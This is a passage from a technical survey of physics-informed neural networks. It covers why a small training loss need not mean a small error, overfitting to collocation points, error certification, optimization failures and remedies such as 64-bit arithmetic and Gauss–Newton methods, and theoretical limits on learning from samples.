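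Even a small exact loss does not always mean a small error. Doumèche and colleagues give the example $x\,u'(x)=0$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with $u(1)=1$, whose only smooth solution is $u=1$. The network $\tanh(px)$ has a mean squared residual of about $0.2/p$ and almost the correct value at $x=1$, so its exact loss tends to 0 as $p$ grows. But the network tends to $-1$ on the left half of the interval, where the error therefore tends to 2. Because the factor $x$ vanishes at 0, the network can change steeply there while adding little to the loss, so this equation has no stability estimate in the mean square.

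Their second penalty, a Sobolev penalty, adds the mean squares of the network and its derivatives up to order $m+1$, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_t$. The number $m$ must be at least the order of the equation and at least half the number of inputs, rounded down. For the convection equation $m=1$ is enough, so the penalty includes second derivatives. The penalty rules out $\tanh(px)$, whose mean squared slope grows like $p$. Theorem 5.8 applies to linear equations with a unique and sufficiently smooth solution. It shows that the best penalized networks and their derivatives up to order $m$ converge in the mean square to the solution and its derivatives if the number of collocation points tends to infinity first, the width tends to infinity next, and $\lambda_t$ tends to 0 last. The ridge penalty is still needed because training also evaluates the Sobolev penalty only at the collocation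 points. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and like Theorem 4.6 it concerns the best networks, which training may not find.

Hashimoto and Iwata (2026), in *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks*, do obtain a rate for the weak residuals of the second section, with networks of limited size. Their bound on the gap between the loss at $N$ points and the true loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many points. The bound grows exponentially with the degree of the equation's nonlinearity. It also depends on the size of the test functions, which grows without limit as they narrow to single points, as in ordinary PINNs. Hashimoto and Iwata still expect the result to be useful for ordinary PINNs.

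### Overfitting in experiments

The theorems show that bad networks with zero training loss exist, but training might never reach them. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, looked for such networks in practice. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons on a fixed grid and compared the training loss with the loss on 10,000 random test points. They had not seen this comparison in earlier work on PINNs.

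Their first case was the convection equation at $\beta=50$, with 400 collocation points and single precision (about seven digits). The training loss fell smoothly to about 0.1 while the test loss stayed large, and the network returned 0 over most of the region. Where the residual was large, it dipped sharply at the collocation points, much as in the example with $s(t)$. The constant function 0 has a loss of 0.5, so a loss of 0.1 suggests that the network did not fit the collocation points very well either, although Andersen and Matsubara describe the optimization as successful.

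The wave equation gives cleaner evidence. Earlier work had solved it in double precision (about sixteen digits) on a grid of 101 by 101, or 10,201 points. Andersen and Matsubara kept double precision and reduced the grid to 12 by 12, or 144 points. Training failed, and again the residual had its minima exactly at the collocation points. Adding a penalty made the same run succeed. The larger grid had helped because its points were closer together.

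For the Allen–Cahn equation, by contrast, the training and test losses stalled together in single precision, which suggests a difficulty in optimization. Double precision fixed the stall, but later in that run the test loss began to rise, so overfitting limited the final accuracy. The next section discusses explanations based on optimization.

Their preferred penalty adds the squared slopes of the residual in $x$ and $t$ at the collocation points, and the corresponding slopes of the initial and boundary errors. Suppose the residual is 0 at two rows a distance $h$ apart. If its slope in time is at most $L$, it can reach $Lh/2$ between them. If its slope is also 0 at the rows and its second derivative is at most $B$, it can reach only $Bh^2/16$, which is much less for small $h$. Even with this penalty, a small loss doesn't guarantee a small error, because $s(t)$ can be constant near every row,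 which makes the slopes of the residual 0 there too.

The table gives their relative root mean square errors in double precision. The last column is for PINNMamba, a specialized architecture. The two methods without the penalty used more than 10,000 points for every equation.

| Equation | Points with penalty | Error with penalty | Error without penalty | Error of PINNMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
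| Convection, $\beta=50$ | 800 | 0.0000054 | 0.0072 | 0.020 |
| Reaction | 456 | 0.000029 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| Wave | 444 | 0.00038 | 0.0081 | 0.020 |
| Allen–Cahn | 4,396 | 0.00036 | 0.055 | 0.27 |

The runs with the penalty took up to a million optimizer steps, and the PINNMamba figures come from an earlier paper, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Computing the extra derivatives in theory doubles the computation per step, though training needs fewer steps and points. An ordinary ridge penalty also made the convection run succeed in single precision, but more slowly and with a higher test loss. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights stopped the overfitting but left a large error.

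Andersen and Matsubara also list the final losses, which show that the same loss can correspond to very different errors for different equations. PINNMamba's relative error was about 2% for both convection and reaction, but its loss was 0.0001 for convection and 0.000001 for reaction. The stability estimate explains this. For convection, a loss of $J$ allows a relative error of about $2\sqrt J$, which is 2% here, if the loss at the points is close to the exact loss and the mismatch at the ends is negligible. The reaction equation, $\partial u/\partial t=5u(1-u)$, can magnify a difference by up to $e^5\approx148$ by $t=1$, so the same accuracy can require a much smaller loss.

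### When the average is the wrong measure

More points and penalties bring the training loss closer to the exact loss. But if the equation has no stability estimate in the mean square, this does not guarantee a small error, and the loss itself has to change.

An important case is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of control theory. Its solution $u(x,t)$ is the lowest expected cost of steering a system from state $x$ at time $t$ until a final time, and the state may have hundreds of components. In *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measure the residual $r$ by its $L^p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the integral of $|r|^p$. The usual loss corresponds to $p=2$. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to places where the residual is large, and $p=\infty$ gives the maximum of $|r|$.

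For one such equation with $n$ state components, they prove that for every $p$ up to $n/4$, there are smooth functions with exactly the right final values, an $L^p$ residual as small as we like and an error as large as we like. For the usual squared residual, this happens from $n=8$ upwards. Part of the difficulty is that large violations in a small region may barely change an average. The region in the fourth section fills one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional box, so a residual of 1000 there adds only 0.0001 to the mean square.

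Wang and colleagues also prove a stability estimate for large exponents. For $n=100$ and quadratic control costs, the exponent has to be about 50 for the residual and above 5,000 for the final condition, which in practice means using the maximum. To approximate the maximum, they draw random points at each training step, move each one 20 times in the direction that increases the squared residual, and train on the resulting points. This reduced the average relative error from 3.47% to 0.27% in a test with 100 state components, and from 6.74% to 0.95% with 250 components.

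The theorem allows the ordinary loss to fail catastrophically. That did not happen in these tests, but the ordinary loss was about ten times less accurate. Raising the exponent directly did not work as a substitute. The error was 2.42% for $p=4$, 54% for $p=8$ and 113% for $p=16$. The theorem guarantees a good solution if the stronger loss is small, but that loss can be much harder to minimize. The moving points may also miss the true maximum, so even a small adversarial loss does not prove that the error is small.

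A problem with one space dimension can have the same defect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Solving Cauchy Problems with PINNs*, consider

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big)^2=0,\qquad u(x,0)=0.$$

The physical solution is $u=0$. But for every $a>0$, the inverted tent $a|x|-a^2t$ for $|x|\le at$, continued by 0 outside, also satisfies the equation except at its three kinks. The kinks have no area, so the tent's mean squared residual is exactly zero. A smooth network can round off the kinks over a width $\delta$. Its residual there is at most about $a^2$, so its mean squared residual shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. For the shock in Burgers' equation, by contrast, a steeper network has a larger mean squared residual.

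A small maximum residual rules out the tents. Let $v$ be a smooth candidate that starts at 0 and vanishes far from the origin. Where $v$ is lowest at a given time, its slope in $x$ is 0, so $\partial v/\partial t$ equals the residual there. The lowest value therefore cannot fall faster than the largest residual, and for the same reason the highest value cannot rise faster. So $|v|$ is at most $t$ times the largest residual, the same bound as for the convection equation with an exact start. A rounded tent has depth about $a^2t$ and a largest residual of about $a^2$, so it is about as deep as the bound allows.

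Wang, Zhao and colleagues also point out that leaving out the boundary condition is a simpler way to get zero loss and a wrong answer. If the problem is on the whole line and the network covers only part of it, the loss does not control what flows in from outside. Such an inflow spoiled the tanh network's convection solution in the fourth section. For the heat equation, the missing information affects every position immediately, and a solution with zero loss can have an arbitrarily large error.

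### Checking a trained network

The check that needs the least computation is to evaluate the loss on many fresh random points. In the example with $s(t)$ and 20 rows, a fall that fills a whole gap would contain about 500 of 10,000 fresh points. If the equation has a stability estimate, the loss on the fresh points then gives an estimate of the error.

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, turn this idea into a certificate for linear equations. If the initial error is at most $\zeta_0$ and the residual at time $s$ has size at most $\zeta(s)$, the error at time $t$ is at most

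$$Me^{\omega t}\zeta_0+\int_0^tMe^{\omega(t-s)}\zeta(s)\,ds.$$

The constants $M$ and $\omega$ limit how much the equation can magnify a disturbance. For periodic convection, $M=1$ and $\omega=0$, which recovers the estimate above. In a two-dimensional convection test with training only up to $t=4$, the bound remained valid up to $t=8$. It overestimated the error by a growing factor but kept the right order of magnitude. For a Navier–Stokes flow, the bound was about 100 times too large, and it was no longer rigorous because the network satisfied incompressibility only approximately.

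The certificate is valid only if the constants and bounds in it are correct. For the Klein–Gordon equation, a wave equation from quantum physics, Hillebrecht and Unger estimated $M\approx164$ by running a solver on random inputs. This gives a lower bound on $M$, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The time integral also needs a quadrature rule. On the rows of our example the rule would return 0, so the certificate would depend entirely on a correct bound for the second derivative of the integrand, which Hillebrecht and Unger include as a separate error term. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) adds a way to compute $M$ and $\omega$ numerically and covers boundary errors even when the equation does not damp disturbances. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) also gives lower bounds on the error, which show whether an upper bound is larger than necessary.

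An estimate of the error can be more informative than a bound on it. For a linear equation, the error solves the same equation with the residual as a source. In *Building Trust in PINNs*, Krasowski, Klausen and colleagues (2026) solve this error equation on a grid to map where the network is wrong and by how much. On a heat equation with a 64 by 64 grid, the map closely matched the true error. For well-trained networks, it was orders of magnitude more accurate than comparing the network with an ordinary grid solution of the same resolution, because the grid method's relative error applies to the network's small error instead of the whole solution. If the network is off by 0.001 and the grid method by 1%, the estimate is off by only 0.00001.

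The method does not give a proven bound. It would miss a steep fall between grid rows, so it makes sense to use different rows from those in training. Krasowski and colleagues tested only linear equations and networks that satisfy the initial and boundary conditions exactly.

Proving that the error is small requires bounding the residual between the collocation points too. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) certifies the value at each point for solutions whose residual and point values both come from the same finite system of equations. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) keep the continuous equation and use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers and rounds outwards. It gives limits that are certain to contain the residual at every time in a given range. In our example, these limits would include the large residual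 during the fall, even if no collocation point lies there.

Tanaka and Yatabe train networks to lie just below and just above the solution. For an ordinary differential equation $y'=f(t,y)$ with a well-behaved $f$, a function that starts below the solution and satisfies $y'\le f(t,y)$ at all times stays below it. Reversing both conditions gives an upper bound. They then use interval arithmetic to check the inequalities over the whole time interval, which proves that the solution lies between the networks. The method worked on nonlinear ordinary differential equations, including some whose solutions become infinite in finite time.

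## Does training find the good network?

Training often fails to find a good network, even when the architecture can represent one. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest early evidence, from experiments on the convection equation. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but better optimizers and more precise arithmetic have since removed many of these failures.

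### One architecture, two outcomes

Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried to solve the equation up to $t=1$ with a space-time network of four layers of 50 tanh neurons. They trained it on random collocation points with L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from its most recent steps. For each speed they tried learning rates (step sizes) between 0.0001 and 2 and averaged the errors over at least ten random starts.

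Krishnapriyan and colleagues found a relative error of 0.8% at $\beta=1$ and 1.1% at $\beta=10$, but 75% at $\beta=20$, 90% at $\beta=30$ and 96% at $\beta=40$. At $\beta=30$ the network fitted the boundary condition but did not reproduce the wave after a certain time.

They then trained the same architecture in stages, starting at a low speed and using the weights from each stage to initialize the next, slightly faster one, up to the target. The errors fell to 1% at $\beta=20$, 2% at $\beta=30$ and 5% at $\beta=40$. Since the architecture can represent the solution to within 5%, nearly all of the original 96% was optimization error.

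Their other remedy divides the time interval into slices. The network learns the first slice, and its prediction at the end of that slice becomes the initial condition for the next. With 10,000 collocation points and slices of length 0.1, the error fell from 74% to about 10% at $\beta=30$ and from 83% to 24% at $\beta=40$. Slices of half that length gave an error of 21% at $\beta=30$, perhaps because errors then carry over between slices twice as often. The method worked better for an equation that combines diffusion with the reaction term $5u(1-u)$, reducing the error from 93% to 2.4%. Slicing gives weaker evidence about capacity than raising $\beta$ does, because the network has to represent only a tenth of the solution in each training run.

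### A plateau in a single neuron

We can see how training goes wrong by adjusting just two weights of a sine neuron, the height $a$ and speed $c$ of the wave $a\sin(x-ct)$. Write $d=\beta-c$ for the error in the speed. With exact averages, the PINN loss is

$$J=\tfrac12a^2d^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

Let $\beta=30$, and suppose training starts from the solution for $\beta=1$, which has $a=1$ and $c=1$. The slope of the loss has magnitude 841 in $a$ and 29 in $c$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope. A step size above $1/842$ would overshoot the best height $a$. One step of size $1/842$ takes $a$ from 1 to 0.0012 and $c$ from 1 to 1.03. The neuron now returns almost 0 everywhere, and its loss is 0.4994, compared with 0.5 for the constant function 0.

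On this plateau the slope in $c$ is $a^2d$, or about 0.00004, because correcting the speed of an almost flat wave hardly changes the loss. At the same step size, $c$ takes about 150 million steps to reach 30. The loss has no false minimum, since both slopes are zero only at $a=1$ and $c=30$.

Raising $\beta$ gradually avoids the plateau. The move from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=2$ starts at $d=1$, and ten steps of size 0.5 bring the speed to within 0.01 of the correct value. A real network has thousands of weights, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues did not use plain gradient descent, so this example shows only a possible mechanism for what happened in their runs.

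### Why progress can be so slow

**Gradients of different sizes.** In the example, the residual pushes $a$ down with a slope of $ad^2$, while the initial condition pushes it up with a slope of $1-a$, which is at most 1. The two balance at $a=1/842$. Multiplying the initial-condition term by 841 moves the balance to $a=0.5$ and raises the slope in $c$ from 0.00004 to about 7. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris proposed adjusting such multipliers automatically during training, and the *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* cover seven schemes for balancing loss terms.

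Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* that the gradients can also conflict in direction. Basir (2023) found in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* that equations with high-order derivatives contaminate the gradients and slow convergence. But balancing does not always help. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues varied the multiplier of the residual at $\beta=30$, the error stayed high throughout.

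**Spectral bias.** Networks usually learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. To see why, let $e$ be the list of errors at the training points, and let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs there with respect to its weights. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate $-A^{\top}e$, so the errors change at the rate

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-Ke,\qquad K=AA^{\top},$$

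where $t$ is training time. The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entries measure how much correcting the output at one point changes the output at another. In very wide networks with standard starting weights, $K$ hardly changes during training. The error then splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of $K$, and each shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$ at the rate of its own eigenvalue $\lambda$. A pattern with $\lambda=1$ falls to 1% of its size by $t=4.6$, while one with $\lambda=0.001$ takes until $t=4600$.

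*Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (Morrow, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that low-frequency patterns typically have larger eigenvalues. The lecture notes reproduce an experiment in which the target is a sum of ten waves of equal height with frequencies from 5 to 50, and the network learns the low-frequency waves first. In the convection experiment, training worked at $\beta=10$, where the solution at a fixed position completes 1.6 cycles by $t=1$, and failed at $\beta=30$, where it completes 4.8 cycles. For a PINN, $A$ also contains derivatives of the residual, so the eigenvalues depend on both the equation and the network.

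**Ill-conditioning.** The condition number of a loss is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. The steepest direction limits the step size, so gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to this ratio. On the plateau above, the curvature is about 842 in $a$ and 0.0000014 in $c$.

Differential operators make the ratio large because they amplify rapid oscillations. On a grid of $N$ points, a first derivative amplifies them by a factor of up to about $N$. Krishnapriyan and colleagues therefore estimate that the condition number grows like $(\beta N)^2$ for convection of strength $\beta$ and $(\nu N^2)^2$ for diffusion of strength $\nu$. With $N=100$, $\beta=30$ and $\nu=1$, the estimates are 9 million and 100 million. They call these estimates approximate and add that conditioning is only one factor. Strong diffusion, for instance, quickly flattens the solution,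 which makes it easy to approximate.

**Causality.** The true solution at a late time depends on the solution at earlier times, but the PINN loss weights all times equally. The constant function 0 satisfies the convection equation and the periodic condition, so a network can have tiny residuals at late times before its early solution is right. Suppose the network follows the wave up to some time and then fades linearly to 0 over a duration $\tau$. By the calculation in the previous section, its exact loss is $1/(2\tau)$ whenever the fade takes place. Following the wave up to $t=0.6$ instead of $t=0.2$ does not lower the loss, so the gradient does not push the fade later until it reaches the end of the interval.

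Causal training, a remedy by Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris, multiplies the residual loss at each time by $e^{-\epsilon S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the residual losses at earlier times. With $\epsilon=1$ and $S=5$ the factor is 0.007, and it rises to 1 as the earlier losses vanish. Training on time slices also fits earlier times first, and its success is some evidence for this mechanism, but a slice also contains fewer oscillations, so the experiment does not separate the effect of causality from that of spectral bias.

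### Landscape, precision or overfitting?

Slow progress does not explain why training stops at a bad solution. Krishnapriyan and colleagues plotted the loss around their trained networks along the two directions of greatest curvature. The surface was smooth at $\beta=1$ and became irregular and lopsided as $\beta$ grew. They concluded that the optimizer was stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. But the plots show only two of thousands of directions, so a downhill path to the solution may still exist.

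Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, argued that such a path exists and that rounding blocks it. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on a grid of 101 by 101 points, with $\beta=50$ for convection. All 2,000 random starts failed on that equation in 32-bit arithmetic (single precision), which is standard in machine learning, while scientific computing often uses 64-bit (double precision). They reasoned that if good and bad solutions sat in separate valleys, some starts should have landed in the good one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the good valley could be very narrow.

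Their next test is more convincing. They took a network at which 32-bit training had stopped, switched to 64-bit arithmetic and continued for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell slightly further without first rising, and the error dropped steeply. Training in 64-bit arithmetic from the beginning solved all four of their test equations:

| Equation | Relative error, 32-bit | Relative error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
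| Convection, $\beta=50$ | 76% | 0.7% |
| Reaction | 98% | 5.0% |
| Wave | 28% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 5.5% |

Successful runs also passed through a stage with a small loss but a large error, and this stage lasted longer for harder equations. Two specialized architectures that had solved the convection problem in 32-bit arithmetic failed when Xu and colleagues reduced the precision slightly.

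The explanation is in the optimizer's stopping test. The L-BFGS routine in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, stops an inner loop when the weights change by less than $10^{-7}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding erases any increase below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to a number near 1, or below about $5\times10^{-7}$ to a number near 10. Small updates therefore disappear, and the routine stops as if training had finished. Rounding would also affect the sine neuron. On the plateau each step should raise $c$ by about $5\times10^{-8}$, so $c$ would stay at 1.03 in 32-bit arithmetic but keep moving in 64-bit arithmetic.

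Precision may not have been the only problem in the failed convection runs. If their average training loss of 0.013 were the exact loss and the two ends matched perfectly, the stability estimate from the previous section would limit the relative error to about 23%, but the observed error was 76%. Either the residual was larger between the collocation points, or small mismatches at the ends added up as the wave crossed the interval.

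As the previous section described, Andersen and Matsubara blame the gaps between the points. Their version of L-BFGS had no built-in stopping test, so PyTorch's test cannot explain why their 32-bit convection run failed. Their own rule ended a 32-bit run once the loss changed by less than about 0.035% over 100 iterations.

The table compares the three explanations with the main observations.

| Observation | Local minimum | Low precision | Overfitting |
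|---|---|---|---|
| Raising $\beta$ gradually works with the same network | Yes | Yes, if it avoids the plateau | Not directly |
| A failed 32-bit convection run recovers in 64-bit on the same points | No | Yes | No |
| 64-bit training fails on the wave equation with 144 points, and a penalty rescues it | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Training and test losses for Allen–Cahn stall together until the switch to 64-bit | Possibly | Yes | No |

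The explanations are compatible. Ill-conditioning slows progress, low precision can stop it entirely, and too few points can let a precise optimizer satisfy the equation at those points without solving it elsewhere. Which one dominates depends on the equation and the number of points. For convection on a dense grid, the recovery in 64-bit arithmetic is strong evidence against a local minimum. For Allen–Cahn, even Andersen and Matsubara do not attribute the 32-bit stall to overfitting.

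The extra digits slow training. *Curvature-aware dynamic precision approach for physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reduces this slowdown by switching to 64-bit numbers only in phases where the loss has high curvature.

### Better optimizers

Adam, the standard optimizer in machine learning, rescales the step of each weight separately but uses only gradients. Second-order methods also use curvature, so they can take long steps in shallow directions and short ones in steep directions. BFGS estimates the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, and stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. L-BFGS saves memory by keeping only a limited number of recent steps. Self-scaled Broyden methods modify the BFGS formula by rescaling the matrix at each step.

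The Gauss–Newton method uses the structure of the loss as a sum of squares. Let $r$ be the list of residuals, including the initial and boundary errors, and let $A$ now contain their derivatives with respect to the weights. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes $r$ to about $r+A\delta$. The method picks the $\delta$ that makes the sum of squares of $r+A\delta$ smallest, which requires solving

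$$A^{\top}A\,\delta=-A^{\top}r.$$

This is the same kind of least-squares problem that a time-stepped method solves at every instant. As long as the linear approximation holds, a full step removes every error pattern that the weights can affect, including those with small eigenvalues that gradient descent reduces slowly. Natural gradient methods work similarly, because they measure the length of a step by the change in the function rather than in the weights.

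For the sine neuron, the first Gauss–Newton step also flattens the wave. But on the plateau the method then changes the speed by

$$\frac{d}{d^2/3+1/(1+d^2)},$$

which is about $3/d$, or 0.1 at the start. It reaches $c=30$ in about 140 steps, compared with 150 million for gradient descent.

Experiments that change only the optimizer give the clearest evidence about capacity. *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (2026) compares three optimizers on an inverse problem for Burgers' equation, in which the network has to fit data as well as the equation. The comparison keeps the network, the number of collocation points, the data and the precision the same. SOAP combines Adam with curvature estimates that take relatively little compute.

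| Optimizer | Error | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scaled Broyden | 0.00010 | 195 s | 4,000 |
| SOAP | 0.00076 | 1,424 s | 180,000 |
| Adam | 0.0053 | 1,803 s | 330,000 |

The same network can reach an error of 0.0001, so its limited capacity accounts for at most about 2% of the error remaining after training with Adam. The good network that the theorems guarantee already existed at this size, so a larger one would not have addressed the main problem.

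In *Self-Scaled Broyden Family of Quasi-Newton Methods in JAX* (2026), self-scaled methods also reached lower errors than standard BFGS in fewer steps on a three-dimensional Poisson equation, using a network with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses self-scaled Broyden because it had beaten Adam and BFGS on several systems of differential equations. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) cites earlier evidence that natural gradient beats L-BFGS on PINN problems, and improves natural gradient by adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Its PINN tests used networks with only two hidden layers of five neurons.

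The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which takes 10.6 megabytes for the 1,153 weights of the Burgers network but would take about 8 terabytes for a million weights. Software can also be an obstacle. *An Adjoint Formulation of Energetic Particle Confinement* (2025), on fast particles in plasmas, trains first with SOAP and then with self-scaled Broyden. Its implementation of self-scaled Broyden could not use graphics processors efficiently or train on small batches of points, which lengthened training and limited the number of points.

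Second-order methods do not always help. *Warped Numerical Calabi-Yau Metrics* (2026), on a geometric problem from string theory, switched from Adam to L-BFGS after 30 passes through 100,000 points. Each pass then took 20 seconds instead of 5, and the loss hardly improved, so the final calculations used Adam for longer.

### Near machine precision

The most accurate results so far come from a search for singularities in fluid equations. A singularity forms when a smooth flow develops an infinite gradient in finite time. An unstable singularity forms only from perfectly tuned starting data, so any small error in a time-stepping simulation pushes the flow away from it. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) avoids time-stepping by rescaling space and time around the moment of blow-up, which turns the growing solution into a fixed profile that satisfies a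 steady equation. The network must find this profile and an unknown number $\lambda$ that sets the blow-up rate.

They studied the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, which is a one-dimensional model of fluid motion, the equations for flow through porous material, and the Boussinesq equations. The Boussinesq equations with a boundary closely resemble the Euler equations for a three-dimensional flow with rotational symmetry. They built known symmetries and the decay at infinity into the networks, which had between a few thousand and tens of thousands of weights. Networks of this size are small enough to use a full Gauss–Newton matrix, which they estimated from random samples and averaged over iterations.

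For the first unstable CCF solution, Gauss–Newton reduced the largest residual to about $10^{-8}$ within 50,000 iterations, which took about three hours on one A100 graphics processor. Adam followed by L-BFGS converged much more slowly and did worse. A second network, trained to correct the remaining, rapidly oscillating error of the first, lowered the largest residual by another five orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-13}$, close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. The three unstable solutions found for the Boussinesq equations had residuals between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, whereas earlier PINN work had achieved an error of about $10^{-3}$.

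The optimizer alone was not enough for the steepest solutions. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), Wang, Léger and colleagues found that training for the second unstable CCF solution stalled at a residual of about $10^{-5}$, most of it from a steep region. Giving this region more weight did not help and could make the whole solution worse, but reducing its weight about tenfold lowered the residual by another order of magnitude. They therefore divided the residual at each point by the local gradient of the solution, so that the loss measures relative rather than absolute error. With a second network, as before, residuals fell to about $10^{-13}$ for all the known CCF solutions and to between $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-11}$ for porous flow.

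In their porous-flow test with $\lambda$ fixed, runs from different random starts all reached a residual of about $10^{-6}$, but their solutions differed from one another by about $10^{-4}$ on average. A small residual alone therefore did not show how accurate a solution was. After the change of loss, the solutions differed by only about $10^{-8}$.

These results are for steady equations and small networks, and each problem needed a great deal of mathematical preparation. Wang, Bennani and colleagues say that they are not proposing PINNs as general-purpose solvers. Morrow and colleagues found that five common architectures failed even with a strong optimizer, self-scaled BFGS, and 64-bit arithmetic. The test problem was the Helmholtz equation for a 475-kilohertz ultrasonic wave in molten metal, with a wavelength of about 3 millimetres and 136 values from a conventional solver as extra data.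 A shallow network built from polynomials reached a relative error of around 1% on the same problem. The failures do not show that the five architectures are unable to represent the wave, and occasional random starts did give better results.

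## Can any training method be guaranteed to succeed?

For many differential equations, some training method is guaranteed to find a good network, but every known guarantee requires far more neurons or training steps than anyone could use. For some other problems, no method can be guaranteed to find a good network, even though one exists. In those problems, the method is given only the target's values at sample points, or only approximations of the problem's data.

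### A spike that the samples miss

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, consider functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube that ReLU networks approximate quickly, meaning that for every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero weights has a largest error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$, 250 weights are enough for an error of 0.000016. A method may sample the function at any $m$ points and then do any amount of computation. Fitting a network to the samples by gradient descent is one such method.

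No such method can match the rate $n^{-\alpha}$ in general, because a small network can make a narrow spike that all the points miss. Three ReLU neurons make one of height $h$ and half-width $w$ around a position $y$:

$$\frac hw\Big[\max(0,x-y+w)-2\max(0,x-y)+\max(0,x-y-w)\Big].$$

Suppose a method takes 250 samples in one dimension. The interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into 500 equal pieces, each with room for a spike of height $h$ and half-width 0.001. Each sample point lies inside at most one piece, so at least 250 of the possible spikes are 0 at every sample. The method returns the same answer whether such a spike points up or down, so in one of the two cases its error is at least $h$.

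The spike must also belong to the class, which limits its height. Ignoring constants, a network with two hidden layers, $n$ weights and no weight above 1 can reach a slope of about $n$. A spike of height 0.01 and half-width 0.001 has slope 10, so about 10 weights produce it exactly. Smaller networks can output 0 everywhere, with an error of at most 0.01, which the rate $n^{-2}$ allows. The spike therefore belongs to the class, and 250 samples cannot guarantee an error much below 0.01.

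Choosing the points at random does not help. If we pick one of the 500 spikes and its direction at random, any fixed set of 250 points misses that spike with probability at least $\tfrac12$, so the average error is at least $h/2$. A random set of points is a mixture of fixed sets, so the same bound applies. Choosing each point after seeing the earlier values does not help either, because those values are all 0 until a point hits the spike.

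In $d$ dimensions, Grohs and Voigtlaender find that the best guaranteed largest error falls like $m^{-\beta}$ with

$$\beta=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\theta L+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}.$$

Here $L\ge3$ is the largest number of layers, counting the final sum, and the weights of a network of size $n$ may grow like $n^\theta$. In the example $L=3$ and $\theta=0$, so $\beta=\tfrac23$. With two inputs $\beta$ would be $\tfrac13$, and halving the error would take eight times as many samples but only 1.4 times as many weights. However large $\alpha$ is, $\beta$ stays below $1/d$, so in ten dimensions an error of 0.01 takes on the order of $10^{20}$ samples. If the depth is unlimited, $\beta=0$. Limits on the size of the weights, such as the ridge penalty of the seventh section, do not remove the $1/d$ barrier.

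Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree $n$ in $d$ variables has about $n^d$ coefficients, and if these polynomials approximate a class of functions with error $n^{-\alpha}$, then $m$ samples are enough for an error of order $m^{-\alpha/d}$. In one variable, a polynomial of degree $n$ that vanishes at $n+1$ points is zero everywhere, so it cannot have a spike between them.

### Average errors and operators

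A narrow spike matters less if we measure the error on average. For the root mean square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that $\beta$ is at most 1.5. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpen this for every $L^p$ norm to roughly

$$\beta\le\frac1p+\frac1d.$$

The spike accounts for both terms. It fills about $1/m$ of the cube, which contributes a factor of $m^{-1/p}$ to the norm, and its height can be about $m^{-1/d}$ even for very large $\alpha$. With $p=2$ and $d=10$, the bound on the exponent is 0.6. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then takes about 2,000 samples, instead of the 22 that the older bound allowed.

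Some methods do achieve a root mean square error of nearly $m^{-1/2}$ when $\alpha$ is large, but Grohs and Voigtlaender add that such a method need not be fast. Any function in the class that matches the samples has at most twice the error of the best method that uses the same points. However, finding such a function is itself a training problem, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

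Averages are also hard to compute, which matters because the exact loss of a PINN is an average over the whole region. For functions in this class, no method, random or deterministic, can estimate an average from $m$ samples with an error that falls faster than $m^{-2}$, or $m^{-1}$ if the depth has no limit. Plain random sampling already gives $m^{-1/2}$.

For operator learning, each sample is an input function and its output. The inputs have infinitely many dimensions, so the term $1/d$ disappears. Grohs and colleagues prove that the rate is at most $1/p$ for DeepONets and for neural operators, including the Fourier neural operator. For the root mean square error, where $p=2$, halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many training pairs in the worst case, even if a small network could approximate the operator well. For the largest error over a compact set of inputs, no method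 can guarantee that the error shrinks like any negative power of the number of pairs.

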